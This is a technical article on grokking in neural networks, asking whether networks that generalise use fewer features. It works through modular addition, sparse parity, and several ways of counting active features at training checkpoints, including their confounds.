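# Do networks that grok use fewer features, and is the generalising solution sparser in itself?

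## Grokking, features and two meanings of "sparser"

Grokking is delayed generalisation in a neural network. The network first learns to answer all its training examples correctly while still failing on unseen ones. Much later, often after thousands more training steps with no visible progress, it begins to get the unseen examples right too. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the effect in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on half of all possible equations for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

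Several groups have since looked inside networks before and after this change, and report that the later network relies on fewer neurons, features or directions. The cause is less clear. The solution that generalises may itself need fewer parts, but the usual training recipe also includes a penalty that removes parts, and some of the tools that count features use a penalty that favours finding fewer of them.

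### A run on modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The input is two numbers a and b from 0 to 112, and the correct output is the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about the order of the symbols. Of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, 30% (about 3,830) formed the training set and the rest formed the test set.

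Training accuracy climbs quickly to 100%, and the network has memorised the training data by about step 1,400. Test accuracy stays low for thousands more steps, then rises to nearly 100% after around 10,000 steps.

The grokking onset is the step at which test accuracy first passes a set threshold. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, set the threshold at 95% and trained a similar transformer on addition modulo 97 from many random starting points. Every network memorised its training data within 250 steps, but among those that grokked, the onset came between step 6,500 and step 21,000. Because the onset varied so much while memorisation always finished early, a change inside the network that happens close to the onset in all these runs would be hard to attribute to memorisation.

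The memorising solution is what the network computes when it fits only the training cases, and the generalising solution is what it computes when it also gets unseen cases right. "Memorising" is a slight exaggeration. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, found that a network at the memorising stage was also right on test pairs whose mirror image was in the training set (it had seen 5 + 9, so it could do 9 + 5), but failed on pairs it had seen in neither order.

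### Adding with waves

Researchers know the generalising solution to modular addition in unusual detail, because Nanda and colleagues took one of these networks apart. The idea is to place the numbers on a circle and turn addition into rotation. Let p be the modulus and k a whole number, the frequency, which sets how many times the numbers 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Write $w_k = 2\pi k/p$. The first layer turns a and b into the cosines and sines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$. The middle of the network multiplies these and combines the products by a rule from school trigonometry. If $\alpha$ stands for the angle $w_k a$ and $\beta$ for the angle $w_k b$, then

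$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

and a companion rule gives the sine of the same sum. The network now has the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, which is the position of a + b on the circle.

The last layer then gives every candidate answer c a score, summed over the few frequencies in use:

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos w_k(a+b-c)$$

Because p is prime, each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when a + b − c is a multiple of p. So c = a + b mod p gets the highest score.

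One frequency would be enough if the scores were exact, but some wrong answers score almost as high as the right one. With k = 14 and p = 113, the right answer scores 1 and an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves separates it from the right one. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, an answer off by 8 scores about 1.4 and one off by 16 scores about 2.6. The researchers also checked that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five from its outputs made the loss (the measure of error) much worse, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%.

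The same solution uses five frequencies, ten directions or several hundred neurons, depending on what one counts. Each frequency needs two directions, a cosine and a sine, and 433 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer closely follow a single frequency each.

The task also doesn't fix the number of frequencies. Four more runs from other random starting points settled on three or four frequencies. He and colleagues trained a wide two-layer network on the complete addition table modulo 23 and found that each of its 512 neurons carried one frequency, but together they covered all 11 possible frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), changing the learning rule was enough to spread a network's dependence over more frequencies. A network can therefore have the right rule without relying on only a few frequencies, which counts against the simplest version of the claim that generalising means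 using fewer features.

### Sparse parity

The other standard task is sparse parity. In the version used in *A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023), the input is a string of 40 entries, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. This is the (40,3) case. The three positions are the same for every string, and the network has to learn which they are. The network has one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and trains on 1,000 random strings out of about 1.1 trillion possible ones. It fits the training strings while its accuracy on new strings stays near chance, and then that accuracy jumps to 100%.

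The task is hard because any one or two of the relevant entries, taken alone, carry no information about the label, so there is no partial answer to improve on. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that test error on *parity* problems of this kind can plateau for arbitrarily long under plain gradient descent. But Merrill and colleagues prove that a small network can compute the rule with eight hidden neurons, one for each combination of the three entries.

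### Neurons, features and superposition

A neuron is one unit in a layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple function, commonly one that returns zero whenever the sum is negative (a ReLU), so a neuron can be described as on or off. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that the term is hard to define. Their working definition, which they call slightly circular, is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. In practice, most researchers use the word to mean a direction in the network's activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons that can be present more or less strongly. The ten waves above are features in this sense.

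A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which Elhage and colleagues call superposition. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

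Superposition makes a count of neurons an unreliable count of features, so some studies of grokking use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few learned directions. It is less clear how much superposition to expect on algorithmic tasks. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) compressed small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, and measured at most about one feature per neuron. Under further compression, the networks lost features and then accuracy. Bereska and colleagues suggest this is probably because such tasks need the same features on nearly every input, whereas superposition causes little interference only when features are rarely active together.

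### Why a lookup table might need more

Intuitively, a network should use fewer features after it groks. To store 3,830 sums as a lookup table, it needs some way to single out each one, while the rule needs ten waves however many sums the training set contains. For parity, memorising means singling out 1,000 strings, while the rule needs eight combinations. Bereska and colleagues interpret grokking as a reorganisation from many overlapping features, which store the input-output pairs, into something compact that captures the rule.

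It is reasonable to expect a generalising solution to use fewer features than a memorising one, but this does not follow from the definitions. A memorising solution need not have a separate feature for each training case, because entries in a lookup table can share features. A generalising solution can also use many features, as the network with all 11 frequencies does.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each training step, is a rival explanation. Once the network fits its training data, the errors barely change the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking those the fit does not need. Nanda and colleagues describe the last phase of grokking as a cleanup in which weight decay removes the remains of the memorising solution. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. In *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026), a one-layer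 transformer trained on addition modulo 113 grokked in all five runs with weight decay and in none of five without regularisation.

Grokking does not strictly require weight decay, since the million-step run by Power and colleagues had none. But when weight decay is used, the feature count may fall because the network found a solution with fewer features, because weight decay removed features that any solution could spare, or both.

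### Fewer in total, or fewer at a time

"The network became sparser" can mean that it uses fewer features over the whole set of inputs (the feature count), or that fewer features are active on any single input (per-input sparsity). A network can become sparser in one sense and less sparse in the other, as a toy case shows.

On a task with 100 inputs, a memoriser could have 100 units, each firing on exactly one input. A generaliser could have 10 units that all fire on every input, with a different pattern of firing strengths for each input.

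| | Memoriser | Generaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Units used over all inputs (feature count) | 100 | 10 |
| Units active on one input | 1 | 10 |
| Share of the used units active on one input | 1% | 100% |

The generalising solution is ten times more compact overall but much less sparse on each input. Generalisation therefore makes the network sparser if you count the units used across all inputs, but less sparse if you count the units active on each input.

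Neuroscientists drew this distinction long before anyone studied grokking. Field (1994), in *What Is the Goal of Sensory Coding?*, contrasted a compact code, which represents the input with fewer cells, with a sparse distributed code, which keeps all its cells but is unlikely to use any given one for a particular image. The memoriser corresponds to what Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, call a local code, with a separate unit for each item. They note that N on-off units can then represent at most N items, and that what the network learns about one item does not carry over to any other. The sparsest possible code per input therefore generalises worst. A common index of sparseness, which *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* applies to simulated neurons, runs from 0 when every unit is always active to 1 when only one unit is active per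 stimulus. If all active units fire equally strongly, the memoriser scores 1 and the generaliser 0.

Generalisation alone does not determine how many features are active on one input, since the solutions to the two standard tasks differ in this respect. In the wave solution to addition modulo 113, all ten directions are active on every pair, except that the sines are inactive when a + b is a multiple of 113. This closely matches the toy generaliser. In the eight-neuron solution to parity, each neuron responds to one combination of the three entries, so exactly one is active at a time, and the solution is both compact and sparse.

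### What the evidence has to answer

Whether the count appears to fall can depend on when one looks. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, tracked a measure of how many directions a network's first layer uses. On modular arithmetic, this measure kept falling for tens of thousands of steps after the network had generalised, and a reading taken at the onset of generalisation was three to five times too high.

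Even if the feature count falls, a before-and-after comparison cannot show that generalisation caused the fall, because training has also gone on for longer and weight decay has had more time to act. The comparison needs a negative control, a network that memorises but never generalises, measured in the same way. Mehendale and Chopra included such controls, and a similar measure fell in them too, though by much less than in the networks that grokked.

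The count might not fall under another training penalty or another measure. In one of Mehendale and Chopra's networks, 65 of 128 directions were enough to preserve the test accuracy, but preserving the outputs to within 10% took at least 122. Only the number needed to preserve accuracy fell during training. It fell because the correct output's margin over the highest wrong output grew, so deleting directions changed fewer answers.

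## How active features are counted at a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved at one step of training. To count features in it, researchers either analyse the weights directly or feed the network a set of inputs and record how strongly each unit responds. At least seven measures are in use. They can give conflicting results for the same network, and some can change even though the network still computes exactly the same function.

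Rescaling is the simplest way for this to happen. In a ReLU network, doubling the weights and bias that feed a neuron doubles its activation, and halving its outgoing weights then keeps the network's outputs the same. A measure based on activations or incoming weights can still change. This matters for grokking because weights often shrink or grow a great deal over a long training run.

In the formulas below, $z_{s,i}$ is the activation of unit i on input s, and there are S inputs and n units. A unit can be a neuron or a feature found by a sparse autoencoder.

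### Neurons that are off

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, use the share of inactive neurons:

$$A=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}(z_{s,i}<\tau)$$

The last term is 1 when the activation is below a threshold τ and 0 otherwise. The mean number of neurons active per input is n(1 − A). For example, if 70% of a layer's 200 neurons are inactive on average, 60 are active.

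Both numbers measure sparsity per input, not the total number of features used. If half of a layer's 100 neurons are active on the average input, A is 50% whether the same 50 neurons fire on every input or all 100 fire on half of the inputs each. The layer uses 50 neurons in the first case and 100 in the second, so telling them apart also requires counting the neurons that pass the threshold on at least one input. Adding neurons that never fire to a layer raises A but leaves the mean number active unchanged.

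The weakness of this count is its threshold, τ. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so τ has to be slightly above zero, which makes the count depend on the scale of the activations. If weight decay halves all activations, some neurons drop below τ even though they still fire on the same inputs.

Threshold counts on weights have the same problem. One of the measures that Mehendale and Chopra track is the share of a matrix's entries smaller than 0.001. They also track Hoyer sparsity, which avoids the problem because it compares two measures of the same weights' total size. For N weights w it is

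$$\frac{\sqrt{N}-\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\|w\|_2$ the square root of the sum of squares. It is 0 when all weights have the same size and 1 when only one differs from zero, and multiplying every weight by the same number has no effect on it.

A rise in the share of inactive neurons is also weak evidence of generalisation, because the share can keep rising while a network loses its ability to generalise. Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps without weight decay. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then collapsed to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. The share of inactive neurons rose as the network grokked, dipped slightly around the peak and then kept rising through the collapse. The overall size of the weights grew throughout, so shrinking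 activations are an unlikely explanation for the rise.

### The smallest subnetwork that gives the same answers

A neuron can fire without affecting any prediction. Merrill and colleagues therefore count only the neurons that a network needs. They rank the hidden neurons by the size of their incoming weights, delete them from the smallest upwards and look for the smallest number k that still reproduces every prediction:

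$$k^{*}=\min\{k: f_k(x)=f(x)\ \text{for all}\ x\in X\}$$

Here f is the full network, $f_k$ is the network with only its k top-ranked neurons, and X is a fixed set of inputs. Merrill and colleagues call the result "effective sparsity", so, confusingly, a lower effective sparsity means a sparser network. The measure compares the predictions of $f_k$ with those of f, not with the correct answers, so it also works on a network that has only memorised.

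The result is the smallest subnetwork under this ranking, but a better choice of neurons might give a smaller one. The ranking does not depend on outgoing weights, so a neuron with large incoming weights stays in even if nothing downstream uses it. Rescaling can also change a neuron's rank without changing any output.

The count also depends on the inputs, because adding inputs to X can raise the count but never lower it. Merrill and colleagues used a test set of 100 strings. If a subnetwork disagreed with the full network on 1% of all possible strings, 100 random strings would have a 37% chance of including none of those.

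The most serious confound is that k* can fall during training only because the margin has grown. The accuracy-based count of directions in Mehendale and Chopra's network has the same problem, but their criterion of keeping the outputs within 10% does not.

### Effective features and Hill numbers

A plain count treats a feature that fires strongly on every input in the same way as one that fires weakly on a single input. Bereska and colleagues weight features by how much the network uses them. They add up each feature's activation over all inputs and divide by the total for all features:

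$$p_i=\frac{\sum_{s}|z_{s,i}|}{\sum_{j}\sum_{s}|z_{s,j}|}$$

The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

F is n if n features have equal shares, and close to 1 if one feature accounts for nearly all the activation. The participation ratio, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, works similarly but uses the squared shares.

The plain count, F and the participation ratio all belong to one family, the Hill numbers, which ecologists use to count species when some are common and others rare. The Hill number of order q is

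$$D_q=\Big(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/(1-q)}$$

At q = 0, every feature with a share above zero adds 1 to the sum, so D₀ is the plain count. At q = 2, the exponent is −1 and D₂ is the participation ratio. At q = 1, the exponent is undefined, but $D_q$ has a limit. Its logarithm is $\ln(\sum_i p_i^q)/(1-q)$, and the numerator and denominator both approach zero as q approaches 1. L'Hôpital's rule gives the limit of the logarithm as $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is the entropy, so D₁ is the exponential of the entropy, F.

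Take four features with shares 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The plain count is 4. For the other two measures,

$$F=\exp(0.5\ln 2+0.25\ln 4+0.125\ln 8+0.125\ln 8)=2^{1.75}\approx 3.36$$

$$\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}=\frac{1}{0.25+0.0625+0.015625+0.015625}\approx 2.91$$

The order of the results is always the same. As *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows, the participation ratio never exceeds F, and the two are equal when all the nonzero shares are. The higher the order, the less the rare features matter:

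| Shares | Plain count (D₀) | F (D₁) | Participation ratio (D₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 4 | 3.36 | 2.91 |
| The same four scaled to 99%, plus 100 tiny features that split the last 1% | 104 | 3.68 | 2.97 |
| Three equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adding a hundred barely used features raises the plain count from 4 to 104 but hardly changes the other two measures. Similarly, in one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, Bereska and colleagues found about 21,000 autoencoder features that were active at least some of the time, but an F of only 5,600.

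The measures can also move in opposite directions. If a network went from the four uneven shares to the three equal ones during training, the plain count and F would fall, while the participation ratio would rise from 2.91 to 3. A claim that a network came to use fewer features is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the measure.

F depends on the scale of each unit's activations relative to the others, but not on their overall scale, because doubling all activations leaves the shares unchanged. Suppose four neurons have equal shares. Multiplying one neuron's activation by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten lowers F from 4 to about 2.2 without changing any of the network's outputs.

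When the units come from an autoencoder, F also depends on the autoencoder's penalty and its number of available features. If the autoencoder splits one real feature into two that always fire together, F counts both, and if it merges two real features into one, F is too low. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using F to compare networks measured with identical settings, not as a literal number of features.

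F adds up each feature's activation over all inputs before comparing features, so it doesn't measure per-input sparsity. The four shares in the example could come from a network in which all four features fire on every input, with strengths in the ratio 4:2:1:1. They could also come from a network in which only one feature fires on each input, always with the same strength. In that network, one feature would fire on half of the inputs, another on a quarter and the remaining two on an eighth each. F is 3.36 in both networks, but each input activates four features in the first and one in the second. The participation ratio and the plain count over all inputs have the same limitation. A fall in F during grokking is therefore evidence only about the feature count, and per-input sparsity needs a separate measurement.

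### Directions in activations and weights

The same formulas can also count directions instead of features. In neuroscience and much of machine learning, "participation ratio" refers to the directions along which activity varies, and each direction's share is its fraction of the total variance. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) uses the exponential of the entropy in the same way.

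A count of directions has an upper limit that a count of features does not. *BenchScope* (2026), which applies the participation ratio to AI benchmark scores, notes that the ratio cannot exceed the number of samples or the number of variables, whichever is smaller. A layer of 512 neurons measured on 50 inputs can therefore score at most 50, and no number of inputs can raise its score above 512. The tiny network from Elhage and colleagues that stored five features in two dimensions would score at most 2. Bereska and colleagues tried a direction count on their autoencoder features but dropped it because this limit prevents it from detecting superposition.

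Effective rank is a direction count for a weight matrix. Any matrix W stretches its inputs by different amounts along a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$ are the amounts of stretching. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of their shares:

$$\mathrm{ER}(W)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i\hat\sigma_i\ln\hat\sigma_i\Big),\qquad \hat\sigma_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

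This is again a Hill number of order 1. It uses only the weights, with no inputs or threshold, so computing it at every checkpoint takes little compute. Mehendale and Chopra also track stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

Researchers disagree on whether to take shares of the singular values or of their squares, and *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) defines a family of effective ranks for each choice. A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a rank of 4 and an entropy-based effective rank of 3.36. With squared values, the same entropy formula gives 2.28, the participation ratio gives 1.77, and the stable rank is 1.38. Comparing "effective" dimensions across papers therefore requires checking which version each paper uses.

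Effective rank can also fall without the network dropping anything it uses. Random initial weights spread over all directions, so they raise the effective rank even if they contribute nothing to the solution. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, weight decay multiplied the weights by 0.999 at every step, so only 2% of each initial weight was left by step 4,000. This decay alone reduced the effective rank of one matrix to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network went on to grok. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measured compression only after step 4,000.

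Effective rank can also fall because a few directions grow. Late in the training of Mehendale and Chopra's other network, which had two layers and no attention, the largest singular value of the first layer doubled while the weakest 63 directions kept roughly their original size. The effective rank fell from 114 to 104 because the strong directions took a larger share of the total. Truong warns that a network with a low effective rank may still depend on its small directions.

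### Concentration on one frequency

For modular addition, researchers know which features to expect, so they can measure how closely each neuron matches one. A first-layer neuron has p weights for the number a, one for each residue from 0 to p − 1. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites this list as a sum of waves. If $P_f$ is the share of the list's squared size at frequency f, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) is

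$$\mathrm{IPR}=\sum_{f=0}^{p-1}P_f^{\,2}$$

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) is 1 divided by the participation ratio of the frequencies, so, unlike the other measures, it is higher when a neuron uses fewer frequencies. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, took the measure from physics and found that it starts to grow sharply around the time a network begins to grok. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, compute it separately for a neuron's weights on a, on b and on the output, then average the three.

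A neuron tuned to a single frequency has an IPR of 1/2, because the transform splits a cosine of frequency f equally between f and p − f, and the squared shares add up to 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. Mehendale and Chopra report an IPR of about 0.02 to 0.03 for unstructured weights with p = 97. The scale depends on the convention, however. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) gives an IPR of 1 for the ideal single-frequency solution, which follows if f and p − f count as one frequency. He and colleagues define the IPR with an adjustable exponent, which gives 1/2 for the same neuron at its lowest setting and 1/4 at the next.

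A neuron with the same weight for every residue is an exception at the top of the scale. Its output doesn't depend on its input, but its weights have only a frequency-zero component, so its IPR is 1 unless one subtracts the mean first. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) reports average IPRs of 0.43 for a network that grokked and 0.53 for one that learned steadily. The second figure is above 1/2, so either that paper uses a different scale or some of the weights have a large constant part.

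The shape of the wave also affects the IPR. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds that ReLU networks learn weights close to a square wave, which jumps between two values. A square wave is perfectly periodic, but its Fourier transform contains weaker waves at odd multiples of the main frequency, so an ideal one has an IPR of about 1/3. Mehendale and Chopra measured an average IPR of 0.33 in their ReLU networks and 0.46 in those with a quadratic activation. The ReLU networks' lower IPR may therefore reflect the shape of their waves rather than a less orderly solution.

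The IPR describes one neuron at a time, so a rising IPR is not evidence that the network uses fewer features. If every neuron uses one frequency but different neurons use different ones, the average IPR is at its maximum even though the network uses many frequencies. In Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer network, the average IPR was 0.46, close to the maximum, but it took about 34 of the 48 possible frequencies to account for 90% of the first layer's Fourier power.

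A neuron's inverse participation ratio (IPR) is evidence of whether it helps the network generalise. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without regularisation, a network could memorise the wrong labels and still answer unseen cases correctly, and its neurons split into a high-IPR group and a low-IPR group. Deleting neurons in order from the lowest IPR reduced accuracy on the wrong labels while test accuracy stayed high. Deleting them from the highest IPR reduced test accuracy, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. An average over all neurons would have hidden this split, so the whole distribution is worth reporting.

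Periodic weights also appear in networks that do not generalise. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* finds that the phases of the waves remain largely in place even when label noise is heavy enough to prevent generalisation. Mehendale and Chopra saw the IPR rise in all 12 of their networks that never grokked, including five trained on random labels.

A network can also generalise without periodic weights where one would look for them. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) studied very small transformers and found clean waves in the outputs but not in the embedding, the layer that turns each number into a list of activations. Across 42 networks per task, test accuracy correlated with how concentrated the outputs were on one frequency. The correlation was 0.65 for addition modulo 10 and 0.37 for addition modulo 7, and the confidence interval for modulo 7 came close to zero.

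### Measuring a series of checkpoints

To show that a count fell during grokking, one has to repeat the same measurement at many checkpoints and hold everything else fixed.

The inputs should be the same at every checkpoint. Modular addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 input pairs, so using all of them is practical. Larger tasks require a fixed random sample, large enough that the result no longer depends on its size. For Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues needed about 20,000 samples before F levelled off. The proportion of training to test inputs should also stay fixed, since a network that has memorised may respond differently to the two.

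Features should be counted in the same layer at every checkpoint, because layers differ. In Mehendale and Chopra's transformer, after grokking, about 18 directions held 99% of the squared singular values in one matrix and about 30 in another. If the measure uses a threshold, the threshold should stay fixed. Because activations can change in scale, it is sensible to repeat the count with a threshold set as a fraction of the layer's average activation. If the measure uses an autoencoder, the number of available features and the penalty should stay fixed.

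One run is not enough, but averaging feature counts from several runs at the same training step can mislead. At step 10,000, some of Mehendale and Chopra's transformers had grokked and others had not, and their test accuracy averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 40 points. An average count at that step would describe neither group. Aligning each run at its own grokking onset solves this. Comparing grokked runs with ungrokked ones at the same step is still useful, because training time and weight decay are equal.

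An untrained network provides a baseline. The random first layer of Mehendale and Chopra's two-layer network had an effective rank of 115 out of a possible 128, so a later reading of 104 is a modest drop.

The negative control is harder to get right. Ideally it has the same settings as the runs that grok, but runs with those settings may rarely fail to grok. Only one of Mehendale and Chopra's 30 main transformer runs failed. Their other six transformer controls used weaker weight decay, and at step 5,000, before any network had generalised, those runs already used more directions than the main runs, so the weaker decay had an effect of its own. Random labels are another option, since there is no rule to find, but they make the training set harder to fit. Mehendale and Chopra's five networks trained on random labels ended at 84% training accuracy, so they had not fully memorised their data.

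Training has to continue until the count settles. Truong proposes recording the grokking onset separately from the step at which the measure comes close to its final level, and excluding runs that never fully generalise. The final level also needs checking, because in some of Truong's runs effective rank levelled off after grokking and then fell again much later, as the weights roughly doubled in overall size.

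| Measure | What it counts | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Share of inactive neurons | Average share of neurons below a threshold on one input | Scale of the activations; neurons that never fire |
| Mean number active per input | Neurons above the threshold on an average input | Scale of the activations |
| Smallest pruned subnetwork | Neurons needed to reproduce the predictions on a fixed set of inputs | Growth of the margin |
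| Effective features (F) | Features used over all inputs, weighted by share of activation | Relative scale of the units; settings of the autoencoder |
| Participation ratio | Features or directions used over all inputs, with most weight on the strongest | Growth of one dominant feature or direction |
| Effective rank | Directions in a weight matrix, weighted by singular value | Decay of the initial weights; growth of a few strong directions |
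| Fourier IPR | How close each neuron is to using a single frequency | Also rises in networks that never generalise |

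## Sparse autoencoders applied through a grokking run

Bereska and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing whether a network uses fewer features once it groks. They trained a small network on modular addition and used sparse autoencoders to track the number of effective features, F, through training. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise. However, this was a single run, reported in a few paragraphs of a long paper about measuring superposition. They call this experiment and the paper's other applications of F a "preliminary, exploratory analysis".

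### The run on addition modulo 53

Addition modulo 53 has 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible pairs, of which 40% (about 1,124) formed the training set. The network turns each number into a list of 12 values, using the same table for both numbers. Two separate matrices map these lists to a layer of 48 neurons, which adds the results and applies a GELU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU. A last matrix turns the 48 activations into a score for each of the 53 possible answers. Bereska and colleagues used one random seed, trained the network for 25,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.0002, and saved a checkpoint every 250 steps, 100 in all.

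They plot F over training but give no values in the text, so it is hard to say how large the drop was. They place it at "epoch 60", at the moment of generalisation, but don't define an epoch. An epoch is normally one pass through the training data, which takes nine steps with batches of 128 pairs, so epoch 60 would be around step 540. Only the checkpoints at steps 250 and 500 would come before that, too few to show the gradual changes they describe before the drop. Epoch 60 is therefore more likely to mean the 60th checkpoint, at step 15,000. Even then, the checkpoints can date the drop only to within 250 steps.

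### Comparison with the local learning coefficient

Bereska and colleagues also tracked the local learning coefficient λ, a measure of a solution's complexity from singular learning theory. As ε gets smaller, the volume of nearby weight settings with a loss within ε of the best loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. A lower λ means that more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged, so the solution counts as simpler.

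The coefficient λ is d/2 in a model with d parameters and no redundancy. For a neural network, researchers have to estimate λ, usually by taking a random walk around the trained weights and recording how much the loss rises. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) use λ to interpret grokking as a move between two kinds of solution that both fit the training data almost perfectly. The theory predicts that the kind with the lower λ will generalise better.

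In the run on addition modulo 53, the coefficient rose and then fell smoothly for the rest of training, while F fell abruptly. The two still correlated at 0.908, which Bereska and colleagues take as a sign that F measures the complexity of the model.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two quantities that fall during training will correlate. If one curve falls in a straight line over 100 checkpoints and another stays flat except for a single drop at checkpoint 60, their correlation is 0.85. The reported p-value, below 0.001, adds little support because successive checkpoints of one run are not independent observations. Comparing the two measures across many separately trained networks would be a better test.

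It is also unclear what a match with the coefficient would show about features. Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, estimated the coefficient for networks of the same design. It grew in proportion to the modulus p in networks that had learned to add, but roughly with p² in networks trained on a random table, where there is no rule to find. For tables up to size 25, it was almost equal to the number of memorised entries, apart from a constant offset. This supports the intuition that a lookup table is more complex than a rule, and that the gap widens as the table grows.

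But the coefficient, which measures complexity, hardly depended on how many frequencies a network used. At the largest modulus that Panickssery and Vaintrob tested, the networks learned between four and seven frequencies, and their coefficients were all within about 10% of each other. So even if F tracks the coefficient closely, that is no reason to think F counts frequencies.

The coefficient also cannot rank solutions from networks of different designs. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) mentions a trial on a sine-wave task in which a wide ReLU network, chosen to represent memorisation, had a lower coefficient than a simple model built from the right waves. The wide network was simpler by this measure because it had so much redundancy.

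### What the features were

Bereska and colleagues think that a compact rule replaces a lookup table stored in overlapping features. The timing of the drop fits this view, but they did not examine the features themselves. In their terms, features overlap in superposition only if F exceeds the number of neurons, which is 48 here, and they don't state in the text whether F was above 48 before the drop.

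Modular addition allows a check that most tasks don't, because the frequencies are visible in the weights. Each number is represented by 12 values, which have room for at most six frequencies in perpendicular directions, since each frequency needs a cosine and a sine. Counting the frequencies the network used at each checkpoint would show whether that number fell when F did.

The two numbers need not be equal, though. Engels, Michaud and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) that an autoencoder with a sparsity penalty tends to spread a circular feature over many latents (the autoencoder's units). If the penalty is on total activation, the autoencoder can reduce it by adding latents around the circle. For example, four latents pointing in the four compass directions can reproduce any point on a circle of radius 1, but a point halfway between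 two of them needs both at a strength of 0.71, for a total activation of 1.41. A fifth latent pointing straight at that point would need an activation of only 1. The added latents raise F even though the network still has a single circle.

This splitting makes F an unreliable count of frequencies, but it is unlikely to explain the fall in F. If clean circles become dominant as the network groks, splitting them should raise F. Splitting could cause the fall only if the autoencoder had split the memorising solution even more finely.

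### One seed and no control

One run cannot show whether F always falls at the onset of grokking or only happened to this time. Repeating the run would not take much computing. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks of the same type, also on 40% of the pairs modulo 53, in a little over a week on ordinary processors. Only 168 grokked. Any others that memorised the training set but never generalised would have made good negative controls, because they had the same settings and training time. Measuring F in both groups would show whether it falls only in networks that generalise.

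The experiment also has no comparison run without weight decay, and the decay's contribution is hard to estimate. The effect of a setting of 0.0002 depends on the training algorithm, which Bereska and colleagues do not name for this run. In AdamW, a common choice, each step multiplies every weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the weight decay. At their learning rate of 0.005, that factor is 0.999999, so a weight with no other updates would shrink by only 2.5% over the whole run. In the older Adam algorithm, with the penalty included in the loss, the same setting could shrink such a weight to almost nothing within a few hundred steps. Weight decay may therefore have contributed anywhere from almost nothing to a large share of the fall.

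F falls abruptly at generalisation, which is some evidence against weight decay as the whole explanation, because slow, even shrinkage would not by itself produce a sudden change. But an autoencoder can suddenly drop a weakening feature once using it would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error, so a gradual change in the network could still look abrupt in F.

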